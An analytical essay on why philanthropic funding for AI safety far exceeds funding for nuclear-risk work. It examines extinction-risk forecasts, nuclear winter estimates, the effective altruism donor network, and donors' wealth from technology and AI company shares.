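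The experts' better forecasts of AI progress don't show that they were also right about extinction. Over all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants' accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risk. Someone can also underestimate how fast AI will improve and still be right that capable AI won't kill everyone.

Reciprocal scoring doesn't settle the matter either. The top fifth of superforecasters at predicting other people's answers put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088 per cent, less than a quarter of the whole group's median. They might be better forecasters in general, but they might also know one another's opinions well, because superforecasters are a small community that has long discussed such questions.

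The participants are another source of doubt. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, wrote that he hadn't noticed substantial machine learning expertise among the participants he met. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually willing to take strange dangers seriously, which would raise the experts' medians.

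Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group changed the other's views much in four months of argument, despite incentives to share their best arguments. The wording of a question also matters a great deal when the probabilities are small. In a separate survey of the public, people gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, rather than percentages. Practised forecasters are probably less easily influenced by wording, but nobody had tested whether the experts' 3 per cent estimate would change if they were asked for odds.

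### Nuclear winter and the lowest nuclear estimates

The nuclear extinction figures depend mostly on nuclear winter. Soot from burning cities could rise into the upper atmosphere, block sunlight and cool the planet enough to ruin harvests for years. Without this cooling, it's hard to see how a nuclear war could kill people on every continent.

Domain experts thought a nuclear catastrophe was twice as likely as superforecasters did, and extinction from nuclear war more than seven times as likely. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the two groups disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of war. Some participants thought that a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that even a global war would. Some also questioned using volcanic eruptions to model the soot from burning cities. One team noted that most of the research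 seemed to come from people who had campaigned for arms control, though it couldn't tell whether they had started campaigning before they got their alarming results.

Founders Pledge calls the science of nuclear winter "shoddy", but its case for funding work on nuclear risk doesn't depend on extinction, since the largest nuclear wars could destroy modern civilisation without killing everyone.

Vasco Grilo, who has worked as a contractor for a charity that plans how to feed people after global disasters, has calculated a risk of nuclear extinction far below Ord's. He multiplied three numbers:

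- a 1.31 per cent chance each year that someone detonates a nuclear weapon in war, based on a Metaculus forecast
- a 4.22 per cent chance that, after at least one detonation, the world can't produce enough food, based on a simulation of the number of weapons, their targets and the soot they create
- a one in a million chance that such a food shortage ends in extinction

The product is about 6 in 10 billion a year. Grilo then combined this with an even lower estimate, based on deaths in past wars, by taking their geometric mean (the square root of the two multiplied together). This gave about 6 in a trillion a year, less than a millionth of the superforecasters' average yearly risk estimate.

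The weakest number is the one in a million, which Grilo based on the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years. That gives the average chance of a species dying out in any one year, but a year of global famine after a nuclear war is far from average. Luke Oman, a co-author of a 2007 study of nuclear winter, guessed that the chance of extinction would be between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 after a war that put 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. Using Oman's higher number and leaving out the lower estimate from past wars gives a risk of about 0.0004 per cent by 2100. That is thousands of times Grilo's result, but still less than a hundredth of the superforecasters' 0.074 per cent.

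Including past wars in the estimate is also questionable, because they lowered it by a factor of about 90 even though none of them involved thousands of nuclear weapons. Grilo accepts that people should distrust a model that gives such a tiny result, but argues that unknown dangers could just as easily mean he has overestimated the risk. That reply is weak because a risk so close to zero has much more room to rise than to fall.

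The simulation is uncertain, because two sets of studies differ by a factor of nearly 70 on how much soot each kiloton of explosive power would send into the upper atmosphere. But the same research on food supplies gives some reason to expect survivors. In its scenario with 150 million tonnes of soot, Australia's output of major crops and fish would be about 24 per cent higher than normal in the second year.

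Grilo compared his nuclear figure with a 0.001 per cent yearly chance of extinction from AI and concluded that donors trying to prevent extinction should concentrate on AI. The size of his ratio, 1.7 million to 1, means little because he calculated the nuclear figure at length but came much closer to guessing the AI one. The ranking is more reliable, since Ord, the superforecasters, the domain experts and Grilo all judged AI more likely than nuclear war to end humanity. A low estimate of nuclear winter widens the gap, but a severe nuclear winter could narrow it, since the nuclear specialists' estimate of 0.55 per cent for nuclear war is higher than the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent for AI.

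### Later nuclear forecasts

Nuclear specialists have since made more detailed forecasts. For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), Williams, Karger and colleagues asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The median estimate was 5 per cent among experts, 1 per cent among superforecasters and 10 per cent in a sample of the American public.

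The superforecasters' 1 per cent is hard to reconcile with the tournament's forecasts. In 2022, superforecasters gave a 1.83 per cent chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. Two years later, superforecasters gave a lower probability to a disaster with a threshold of about one-eightieth as many deaths, over a period about seven years shorter. The participants were not necessarily the same people, and the tournament was held soon after Russia invaded Ukraine. But if the later forecast is better, the tournament's 4 per cent for nuclear catastrophe was too high, and the superforecasters' case for putting nuclear weapons first is weaker than it seemed.

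Williams and colleagues also asked what might reduce the danger. The median expert thought that a crisis communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states would cut the risk by a quarter, and that a bundle of six policies would halve it. Experts put the chance of governments setting up the network at 15 per cent, or 25 per cent if somebody spent $500 million promoting it. That sum is about 11 years of nuclear philanthropy, which Longview estimates at $45 million a year. The superforecasters expected smaller benefits. These forecasts give donors some basis for judging tractability, which the probability of a war alone does not.

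### Whether the estimates came before the grants

Ord's figures appeared in March 2020, after the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had started. His book could have influenced donors around 2020 and 2021, when AI safety funding probably overtook nuclear funding, but the tournament's figures weren't published until 2023. The published estimates may have helped AI giving to grow, but its earliest funders began giving before these estimates appeared.

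Estimates were also published long before the funding arrived. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a survey that put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5 per cent from AI and 1 per cent from nuclear war. The tournament's forecasters reached the same five-to-one ratio 14 years later, but hardly any donors acted on it in 2008. High estimates of nuclear danger didn't reliably attract funding either. In the 2005 Lugar Survey, the median estimate among 79 specialists in national security and nonproliferation was a 20 per cent chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. Hewlett began its nuclear programme three years later in response to a political opening.

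Some donors tie their decisions to such estimates. The Future Fund, which made grants in 2022, put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at about 5.8 per cent. It offered prizes for arguments that would change this estimate, so it presumably intended to use it in its grantmaking. To win a prize for lowering the estimate, an argument had to bring it down to the equivalent of 1.4 per cent.

The people who make the estimates and the people who use them also know one another. When Ord's book came out, 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation in the effective altruism movement, described him as one of its advisers in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*. Carlsmith produced his estimate while working for Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, which also funded the survey by Williams and colleagues. In a discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing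 “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, a reader quoted the full report's finding that about 42 per cent of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters.

Estimates from these circles partly reflect a view that donors in them already held. Ord was discussing existential risk in public before his book appeared, and in *Fireside Chat with Toby Ord* (2018) he traced concern about it back to nuclear war in the twentieth century. Friends and advisers could have convinced a donor that AI was a serious risk well before the 1 in 10 estimate appeared in print.

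But shared membership doesn't fully explain the estimates. Superforecasters, few of whom had attended a meetup, rated extinction from AI about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear war, almost the same ratio as the domain experts. The experts' closer ties to the movement may have raised their estimates of AI risk, but they also gave higher estimates than the superforecasters for nuclear war. Coefficient's funding didn't produce a favorable result either, since the survey it paid for gave more prominence to nuclear experts' warnings.

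The estimates best explain the choices of donors who want above all to prevent extinction, including why they would rank AI first. They may also explain why Coefficient spent most of its nuclear money on studying the climate after a war. Soot and famine are the main way a nuclear war might end humanity, so this research helps estimate that risk.

Higher estimates of extinction risk from AI explain little about donors with other aims. MacArthur and Hewlett have cited jobs, accountability and the safety of power grids and hospitals as reasons for funding AI work. Founders Pledge accepts that the largest wars matter most and still recommends nuclear giving. Since making his calculation, Grilo has changed how he compares causes. He now prefers to use expected deaths per year for each dollar already spent, and on that basis he finds it unclear whether AI or nuclear war is more pressing.

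## Donor networks rooted in effective altruism

Many of the donors who act on estimates of extinction risk know one another. They share advisers, hire from the same organisations and fund many of the same grantees, and most of these connections come from effective altruism. If this network created the funding gap, most of the gap should disappear when its money is excluded. There should also be a written record of when and why its members chose AI over nuclear risk.

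### From GiveWell to Coefficient Giving

Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell in 2007 to look for charities that do the most good with each dollar. In 2011 Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, started a foundation called Good Ventures. The two organisations became partners, and a unit called GiveWell Labs began studying causes that GiveWell's usual methods didn't cover. That unit became Open Philanthropy and is now Coefficient Giving.

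The staff first made a "shallow investigation" of each possible cause, mostly by reading and talking to experts, and judged its importance, tractability and "crowdedness", the opposite of neglectedness. They then studied the best candidates in more depth before hiring specialists or making large grants. When they set their goals for 2014, they expected to commit $5 million to $30 million a year to a chosen cause.

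In *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas* (2014), Alexander Berger, who later became the organisation's chief executive, ranked biosecurity first, research on geoengineering (cooling the planet artificially) second and AI third. He wasn't confident that AI belonged there. Most AI researchers didn't seem worried about powerful autonomous systems, and he guessed that AI would receive less money than the other two. Karnofsky disagreed in an added note, writing that the stakes justified work on AI even if that work had a fairly low chance of making a difference.

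Open Philanthropy's staff had paused their study of AI when they learned that the Future of Life Institute was planning a conference on it, and they sent two people. After the conference, an open letter convinced them that many experts saw real risks, and Elon Musk promised $10 million for research. Open Philanthropy (2015) said the conference had greatly changed its views, but it still ranked biosecurity first and AI among several second priorities. In 2016, Karnofsky announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the organisation would make a larger "bet" on AI that year than on its other subjects.

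A few people had moved AI from third place to first in about two years. They were choosing for donors who could fund any of their choices.

### How the network turns a judgement into grants

Coefficient finds most of its grants through its own research, so its choice of causes largely determines which organisations it considers. According to Manifund, 43 of the 119 people who work on Coefficient's grants are on teams focused on AI. In September 2026 Coefficient invited founders to propose new organisations, offering from $200,000 to more than $200 million each. It automatically filters out proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI, which would exclude a nuclear institute with no link to those risks.

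Advisers bring in donors who have no staff of their own. Longview designs giving strategies for people who give at least $1 million a year and opens its private funds to those giving more than $100,000. It directed more than $75 million in 2025, and one of its staff said more than $60 million of that, about four-fifths, was for AI. Coefficient is also expanding its advice to other major donors.

In regranting, a funder gives a budget to someone closer to the work and lets that person choose the grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has around 40 regrantors, whose budgets total about $20 million. That is nearly half of what Longview estimates all donors give to nuclear risk in a year.

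Manifund (2026) describes how a small grant of this sort can lead to a very large one. In August 2023 four people gave $143,000 through its platform to start Timaeus, a research group. Timaeus grew and later merged with Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient. The example shows that a new AI safety group could go from its first donors to the field's largest donor within three years. It doesn't show how often such grants succeed, because Manifund chose it while raising money for its regranting programme.

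Training programmes produce people who can apply for these grants. BlueDot Impact runs courses on AI safety, pays people to change careers, and offers up to $200,000 to start a project. It also introduces founders to Coefficient and Longview. In 2025 Coefficient gave BlueDot $25.6 million for three years, and it later transferred its own career grants programme to BlueDot. By November 2026 BlueDot had made 1,276 grants, nearly all of them that year. By comparison, Carnegie made a little over 600 nuclear grants in four decades. BlueDot's grants averaged about $7,000, but they reached many people who had never worked in the field.

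The nuclear field also has training programmes, but some of the people MacArthur's last grants helped bring in soon left for lack of funding. Newcomers to AI safety have a much better chance of finding another funder when their first grant runs out.

### Removing the network's money

Readers can use Manifund's list of AI safety funders to estimate how much of the money depends on this network, but they first have to decide which funders belong to it.

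Coefficient and the Transformative AI Fund have clear roots in effective altruism. Coefficient grew out of GiveWell, and the Transformative AI Fund succeeded a fund that began as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism. The connection is nearly as clear for Longview and Macroscopic. Longview's nuclear fund raises money through Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to effective charities. Macroscopic funds AI work alongside animal welfare, a combination common in effective altruism but unusual elsewhere.

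The Survival and Flourishing Fund is harder to classify as rooted in effective altruism. Its main donor, Jaan Tallinn, has closer ties to the circle around Eliezer Yudkowsky than to GiveWell, and Yudkowsky was warning about advanced AI before effective altruism existed. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and Manifund are also uncertain cases. JueYan Zhang, who founded the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, came from the asset manager BlackRock, and Manifund's founder came from the prediction market Manifold. But Zhang makes some of his grants through Manifund, and both funds work with many of the same people as the funders more clearly rooted in effective altruism.

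Schmidt Sciences is the funder most clearly outside these networks. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and his wife Wendy fund its work in many areas of science. Even so, the advisory board of its AI safety programme includes Zhang and Ajeya Cotra, a former Open Philanthropy researcher.

Several funders enter the table only in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation gets its money from its stake in OpenAI, and a German technology investor, Jan Beckers, pays for the GTR AI Safety Fund, so both count as outsiders here. BlueDot is grouped with Coefficient, one of its main funders. Tallinn is the largest named backer of Lightcone Commons, which is therefore grouped with the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Astralis is another doubtful case because it pools money from more than a dozen donors, none of them dominant.

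In the table below, each row adds more funders to the outsiders and shows how much AI safety would have received from outsiders alone.

| Funders counted as outside the network | 2025 | 2026, expected |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidt Sciences only | $10M | $20M |
| Also the OpenAI Foundation and GTR AI Safety Fund | $10M | $280M |
| Also the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons | $45M | $389M |
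| Also the Tactical Opportunities Fund, Manifund and Astralis | $66M | $537M |
| Also Longview and Macroscopic | $156M | $837M |

Nuclear risk work received between $30 million and $45 million in 2025, and AI risk work received 13 to 19 times as much. If Schmidt Sciences is the only AI funder outside the effective altruism network, AI funding without the network was at most a third of the nuclear total. Counting the Survival and Flourishing Fund as outside the network too raises AI funding to the higher nuclear estimate, and adding the other doubtful cases raises it to about 1.5 to 2.2 times the nuclear total. If only Coefficient, BlueDot and the Transformative AI Fund belong to the network, AI funding without them was still 3.5 to 5 times the nuclear total.

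The nuclear total also includes some of the network's money. Longview and Founders Pledge supply part of the nuclear consortium's $10.2 million over two years, so removing their share would lower the total by less than about $5 million a year. They also make some nuclear grants outside the consortium, but their nuclear giving is too small to change the result much.

Whether funders outside these networks alone give more to AI risk in 2026 than nuclear risk receives depends mainly on the OpenAI Foundation. With its expected $250 million, they would give AI about six times what Longview estimates for nuclear risk. Without it, Schmidt Sciences and the GTR fund would give about $30 million, less than nuclear risk receives. The foundation's programme also covers young people's use of AI and defences against pandemics, and some of that work wouldn't count as AI safety. If the foundation gives only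 the $130 million it was preparing in June, funders outside these networks would still give AI more than three times the nuclear figure.

Some of the 2026 money in the doubtful rows also comes from the network. Moskovitz, Coefficient's main donor, is giving about $29 million through the Survival and Flourishing Fund and planned to give about $5 million through Lightcone Commons.

Manifund belongs to the community it describes and wrote its list mainly for people seeking AI safety money there, so it probably knows the network's funders best. The list has 13 rows, while Manifund's separate grants database covers more than 800 funders. Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the database's subject labels and that some fund totals are guesses, so it is hard to tell from the database how much the other funders give.

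Two omissions for 2025 are easier to measure. The Future of Life Institute gave $7.1 million, and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, has a fund of a little over $10 million that it spent mostly in 2024 and 2025. Adding both to Schmidt Sciences brings the total from funders outside the network to at most about $27 million, still below the lowest nuclear estimate. Astralis could add up to about $30 million more, depending on how much of its early spending fell in 2025. The omissions weaken the claim that AI would have received less than nuclear risk without the network, but they are far too small to replace Coefficient's $409 million.

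Subtracting the network's money also assumes that its donors would have given nothing to AI risk if the network hadn't existed. Some might have reached the same view on their own or through other advisers. The calculation measures how much money passes through the network, which is an upper limit on how much giving the network caused.

### Why the network gave nuclear risk a lower priority

Berger thought nuclear weapons could do as much extreme damage as the three dangers at the top of his list, but he left nuclear weapons off because the field was more crowded. In 2014 he estimated that philanthropists gave tens of millions of dollars a year to nuclear security, and he knew of no other danger except climate change that received more than single-digit millions.

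GiveWell's *Nuclear weapons policy*, a shallow investigation published the following year, cited a consultants' estimate of $31 million a year for 2010 to 2012. MacArthur and Carnegie each gave about $10 million. Hewlett was leaving the field, and the Sloan Foundation, another large American funder, had already left. The investigation also counted government agencies, such as the National Nuclear Security Administration, whose budget was $12.6 billion, including $1.9 billion for non-proliferation. But it noted that governments gave at most limited support to the policy research, advanced education, advocacy and unofficial diplomacy that foundations paid for.

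They saw gaps in nuclear policy work outside the United States and in advocacy inside it. The gap abroad was larger, but their advisers thought it would be hard for a new American donor to start there. One of those advisers, Carl Robichaud, was then at Carnegie and later moved to Longview to run its nuclear programme.

The investigators also expected limited benefit from work on American and Russian arsenals, which had shrunk steadily since the Cold War and might keep shrinking without more philanthropy. That reasoning looks much weaker now that New START has expired and both countries may deploy more warheads. The investigation also contains evidence that nuclear grants can work very well. Foundation money helped bring about the Nunn-Lugar Act of 1991, under which the United States paid to dismantle weapons in the former Soviet Union. The investigators credited the act with removing 7,514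 warheads, about 15 per cent of the American and Soviet warheads that existed when it passed.

Crowdedness was a reasonable argument against funding nuclear risk in 2014, when the field received many times more philanthropic money than AI risk. AI risk is now about 13 to 19 times as crowded, so the same argument favours nuclear risk unless donors also count government money.

80,000 Hours has made the argument about government money most explicitly. Its profile *Nuclear weapons* estimates that governments spend about $10 billion a year on reducing nuclear risk, but counts this as $1 billion of "quality-adjusted" spending because much of the money goes to counter-terrorism and non-proliferation, and little to preventing the largest wars. An earlier version gave a range of $1 billion to $10 billion. 80,000 Hours says it is extremely uncertain about the current figure, and the tenfold discount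 is a guess.

Whether a donor counts this government money matters more than the exact amount. The $1 billion is about 33 times the lower estimate of nuclear philanthropy, a larger ratio than that of AI to nuclear philanthropy. Counting all of it makes sense only if government money pays for the same kind of work as an additional private grant would, and the 2015 investigation suggested that it mostly didn't.

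The comparison between nuclear risk and AI has changed since 80,000 Hours judged nuclear risk probably less neglected. At the time, it estimated that philanthropists spent $50 million or more on preventing AI catastrophes. Donors gave AI safety more than ten times that in 2025. For 2026, Coefficient's known grants and other funders' plans total about $1.1 billion, excluding the OpenAI Foundation. Some of those plans may fall through, and Coefficient's share includes other catastrophic risks. Still, AI safety may already receive as much from philanthropists as 80,000 Hours estimated that governments spend on nuclear risk, not counting what governments and companies spend on AI safety.

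80,000 Hours' other reason is its focus on catastrophes from which humanity would never recover. It thinks there is roughly a 1 in 10 chance that a nuclear war will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. But it puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about 1 in 10,000, a tenth of Ord's estimate. By these numbers, only about one in a thousand wars of that size would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

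80,000 Hours recommends work on preventing nuclear war, which it calls one of the most pressing problems even for people who set existential risk aside, but it ranks the problem below its highest-priority areas. Its main product is career advice, so this ranking affects which field talented people enter, and later which field has projects to fund.

### Members who wanted more nuclear funding

Soon after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Nathan Young asked on effective altruism's main discussion site why none of the movement's funders had replaced MacArthur's nuclear funding. The movement was rich at the time, and some of its best-known members were recommending nuclear charities.

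People replied that at least one funder had seriously considered supporting the Nuclear Threat Initiative, that MacArthur might have had good reasons to leave, and that a new funder would need a lot of time to find the best of the 88 organisations MacArthur had supported. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours who had recommended the Nuclear Threat Initiative, guessed that a donation to it would do 1 to 10 per cent as much good as one to the Long-Term Future Fund.

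If Todd was right, AI was 10 to 100 times as good a use of money as nuclear work. Todd's number was a quick guess about two particular recipients, but someone who accepted it could think nuclear work was worthwhile and still give to AI. AI funding has grown a great deal since, so by the movement's formula an extra dollar for AI should now have a smaller advantage, unless AI has also become more dangerous or easier to make safe.

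Young is now an evaluator for Lightcone Commons, which expects to distribute about $45 million in its first round. Longview estimates that nuclear philanthropy totals about that much in a year.

Longview had planned to replace much of MacArthur's money. It hired Robichaud and a second grantmaker, Matthew Gentzel, and expected about $10 million a year from the Future Fund, which the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX financed. After FTX collapsed in November 2022, Longview's nuclear programme had only about $500,000 to allocate in 2023. Open Philanthropy, meanwhile, had raised its standard for grants and was concentrating on AI and biosecurity.

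The network's nuclear money disappeared because the Future Fund failed and no other large donor in the network had made nuclear risk a priority. AI safety also lost the Future Fund's support, but it still had Open Philanthropy's.

*Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* (Todd, 2024) draws on more than 25 conversations with people working on catastrophic risks. Todd wrote that Open Philanthropy's share of funding had grown even larger since FTX failed. He thought $1 billion in an independent foundation might be worth several times as much as the same sum added to Open Philanthropy, and gave nuclear security as an example of a subject getting almost nothing from the effective altruism community.

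Todd also made a fuller case for nuclear security that year, arguing that governments can't easily pay for some work, such as lobbying to change their own policies, and that experts with decades of experience were losing their jobs. He suggested that a group of smaller donors could give Longview's programme $3 million or more a year. He didn't claim that this would do more good than funding AI safety, and thought it would suit donors sceptical about AI risk.

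A reader of Todd's post asked why Open Philanthropy didn't simply double nuclear funding, since the cost would barely affect its budget. Todd replied that its staff had limited time, and that small grants in an unfamiliar subject would take time from larger grants elsewhere. An organisation that already has a large AI team needs less staff time to make another AI grant than to make its first nuclear one. This is a practical reason for the funding gap, and it doesn't depend on how dangerous nuclear war is.

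Another reader objected that the movement's focus on extinction led it to underestimate disasters that people survive, because a civilisation rebuilding after a nuclear war would have fewer easily available resources and might never recover fully. Ord replied that he had allowed for this. For dangers such as nuclear war, he had assumed that civilisation was about ten times as likely to collapse as humanity was to go extinct immediately, but that humanity had a 90 per cent chance of recovering from a collapse. Allowing for collapse roughly doubled his estimate.

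If that assumption were reversed, so that no collapsed civilisation ever recovered, Ord's estimate of the risk from nuclear war would rise from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 180. His estimate for AI would still be 18 times as high. But Ord also said that he had left out indirect effects, such as how being on the brink of nuclear war might make other disasters more likely, and these could raise the nuclear estimate further.

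Two organisations have kept the network's nuclear work going. Longview Philanthropy's nuclear giving appears to be modest, because its total giving for 2025 exceeds its AI giving by only about $15 million, and that remainder also covers its other causes. Longview now focuses particularly on how AI might affect nuclear weapons, which may help it attract nuclear funding from donors who came to it because of AI. The consortium it helped to found held a second call for proposals in May 2026.

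The charity Founders Pledge advises entrepreneurs who have promised part of their wealth to good causes. Its catastrophic-risk fund pays for nuclear work alongside AI safety and biosecurity, and describes itself as one of the largest philanthropic funders of backchannel diplomacy between rival powers. Its advisers reason much as Coefficient's do but recommend more nuclear work, partly because they look for neglected projects, such as limiting a war that has already begun.

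Giving What We Can tells its donors that only about 0.005 per cent of philanthropy goes to nuclear risk. The network therefore knows about the shortage of funding, but has chosen to meet only a small part of it.

### Is the network only a channel for risk estimates?

Someone could accept this history and still deny that the network explains the funding. On this view, donors give to AI because they believe it is more likely to destroy humanity than nuclear weapons are. Advisers and regranters only help them act on that belief, and anyone who shared it would make the same grants.

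The case of geoengineering supports this objection. Berger ranked it above AI in 2014, and the network's staff thought it promising and had the same donors to fund it, but it never became a cause on the scale of AI. If the network had simply funded whatever its members had once chosen, it would have kept the original ranking. Instead, the staff changed their minds about AI after hearing from experts, and funding shifted accordingly.

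But the first choice depended on how crowded each field was, not on a higher risk estimate for AI. Berger gave each of his three leading dangers a possible risk of 1 per cent or more over 50 to 100 years, and considered nuclear weapons comparable in the harm they could do. Ord's book and the forecasting tournament, which gave higher figures for AI, came years later.

The network also affected which arguments its staff heard. Berger wrote that most people who compared global catastrophic risks seemed to have connections to effective altruism, and that his organisation had strong ties to the movement. He and his colleagues also spoke to nuclear specialists, who couldn't easily say whether nuclear war mattered more than AI. People who made such comparisons often cared about the distant future, which makes extinction count for more.

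The delay between the risk estimates and the funding is the strongest evidence that the network did more than pass on beliefs. By 2008, researchers had published estimates that put the extinction risk from AI above that from nuclear war, but hardly anyone funded work on AI risk. AI safety became a large cause only after Open Philanthropy had staff to choose grants, and advisers and training programmes had helped create organisations that could spend them. The estimates probably explain why the network chose AI and still does, but the network itself turned that choice into hundreds of millions of dollars in grants.

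### What a nuclear network could have raised

By 2014, the nuclear funders Carnegie, MacArthur and Ploughshares had worked together for decades, but their network lacked a donor with billions of dollars who was still choosing a cause. MacArthur and Carnegie had large endowments, but nuclear risk competed with their many other programmes for a share of the annual budget.

If Karnofsky had come back from a conference in 2015 convinced that nuclear war was the greater danger, he could have roughly doubled the field's money with the $5 million to $30 million a year that his organisation then had in mind for a cause. The field could probably have used the extra money, since Longview's consortium later found $68 million worth of promising proposals in a single call. The network could also have paid for training and new organisations, as it did for AI.

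Raising $566 million a year would have been much harder. Nuclear organisations would have had to grow more than tenfold in a field where governments keep much of the relevant information secret and few employers outside government need the skills. AI safety groups can recruit from technology companies that employ thousands of people. AI donors also kept gaining new reasons to increase their grants as models became more capable.

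A cause can attract large sums without effective altruism. Berger estimated in 2014 that American philanthropists were giving hundreds of millions of dollars a year to climate change. Climate change had a mass movement and a growing clean energy industry, neither of which nuclear risk has had since the Cold War. A nuclear network with the same staff and donors would probably have raised tens of millions of dollars a year more, perhaps over $100 million. That would have made up for MacArthur's exit several times over but still left nuclear risk with much less than AI safety receives today.

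## Wealth from the technology sector

Most of the largest AI safety donors made their money in technology, which could explain the funding gap. Their fortunes may have allowed much larger gifts than older foundations could afford. They may also prefer AI risk to nuclear risk because they understand software better than missiles and treaties.

If only the size of the fortunes matters, we should see technology donors supporting many different causes, and a rich donor worried about nuclear war should have been able to transform that field too. If familiarity with AI matters, we should see technology donors consistently favour it, with those who know it best giving it the largest share of their money.

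### The fortunes behind the grants

Dustin Moskovitz co-founded Facebook in 2004 and later Asana, which makes software for managing work. Jaan Tallinn helped build Skype, the internet calling service that eBay bought in 2005. Eric Schmidt ran Google for a decade. The funders that rely mainly on these fortunes are Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Schmidt Sciences. Together they gave about $454 million to AI safety in 2025, or 80 per cent of the total for all listed funders. These donors got rich from social media, internet calls and web search years before AI companies were worth much.

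The main nuclear funders are foundations endowed from older fortunes. Andrew Carnegie made his in steel, and John D. MacArthur in insurance and Florida property. Boards now manage both endowments. US law requires private foundations to pay out about 5 per cent of their assets a year, and a board that wants its foundation to last can't spend much more than that. A larger nuclear programme therefore usually means a smaller programme on something else. A living donor who hasn't yet committed most of a fortune can take up a new cause without cutting an old one.

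In 2025 alone, Coefficient gave almost as much to reducing AI and other catastrophic risks as MacArthur gave to nuclear security in three decades.

One living donor did choose nuclear risk on this scale. In 2001 Ted Turner, the founder of CNN, promised $250 million over five years to set up the Nuclear Threat Initiative with Sam Nunn, a former senator. That was $50 million a year, slightly more than the whole field received in a typical year of the late 2010s. But Turner held much of his wealth in AOL Time Warner shares, which lost most of their value over the next two years. By 2015 the organisation's entire budget was about a third of what Turner had promised each year. The field had few donors like Turner and no one to replace his gift at the same size.

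### Donors who grow richer as AI advances

Some AI safety donors hold shares in AI companies. When models improve, these companies earn more, their shares rise, and the donors have more to give. The same improvements may make AI more dangerous, so funding to reduce the risk can grow as the risk does.

Several of the main funders of AI risk work have held shares in an AI company since 2021, when Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round. Moskovitz, Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now called Macroscopic) also invested. Outsiders can't tell how much of their current giving depends on those shares.

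Anthropic's seven founders, the clearest example of the effect, have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares. The pledge was worth about $38 billion at the company's February 2026 valuation and nearly $80 billion by October (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). It was worth $112 billion at the price of Anthropic's public share sale in November.

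Nuclear donors have no similar financial link to the danger they work on. Shares in weapons makers may rise with international tension, but these donors' fortunes don't depend on those shares.

Giving that depends on AI share prices could also fall at a bad moment. If a serious accident caused the shares to crash, safety funding would shrink just when governments and companies most needed independent research. If the shares fell because AI research had stalled, losing some of that funding would matter less, since the danger might have fallen too. AI safety groups have already lost one large funder suddenly, when FTX collapsed.

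Ordinary trading can change the value of pledged shares by billions of dollars. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and later traded at around $99. That fall cut the value of the founders' pledge by about $17 billion within hours, roughly 30 times the funding AI safety received in 2025.

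### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. When it restructured in October 2025, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received about 26 per cent of the new for-profit company. According to a New York Times report on the foundation's tax filing, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), the foundation started 2025 with about $14 million and ended it with about $167 billion in OpenAI shares and rights to shares, which made it the largest American charity.

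The stake has probably risen in value since. Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, which relies on CNBC's unnamed sources, puts OpenAI's value at $1.25 trillion in November 2026, up from $852 billion in March. A 26 per cent share would be worth $325 billion, though selling shares to new investors reduces the foundation's percentage.

The OpenAI Foundation gives away very little of its wealth. In 2025 it granted about $41 million to more than 200 organisations. In March 2026 its chair, Bret Taylor, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year in life sciences, jobs, community programmes and "AI resilience", its name for work on the dangers of AI. The $1 billion includes early spending from the $25 billion it has promised, with no published deadline, for AI resilience and curing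 diseases.

A billion dollars is about 0.6 per cent of what the OpenAI Foundation owned at the end of 2025. The rule that US private foundations distribute about 5 per cent of their assets each year would have required more than $8 billion, but it doesn't apply, because the OpenAI Foundation isn't legally a private foundation.

Much of the money announced so far is for other causes. The foundation announced $100 million for life sciences in April, and *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million in additional funding for scientific datasets in September. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists 163 community nonprofits sharing $50 million. In October the Rockefeller Foundation (2026) announced a joint $50 million programme to help cities use AI in public services.

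The AI resilience programme's spending is harder to trace. In June its head, the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants. The programme covers engineered pandemics, cyberattacks on critical systems, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. An even split among these four areas would give model safety about $33 million. According to Manifund, the foundation hadn't published the recipients by 1 November, so outsiders couldn't check how much of the money would count as AI safety funding.

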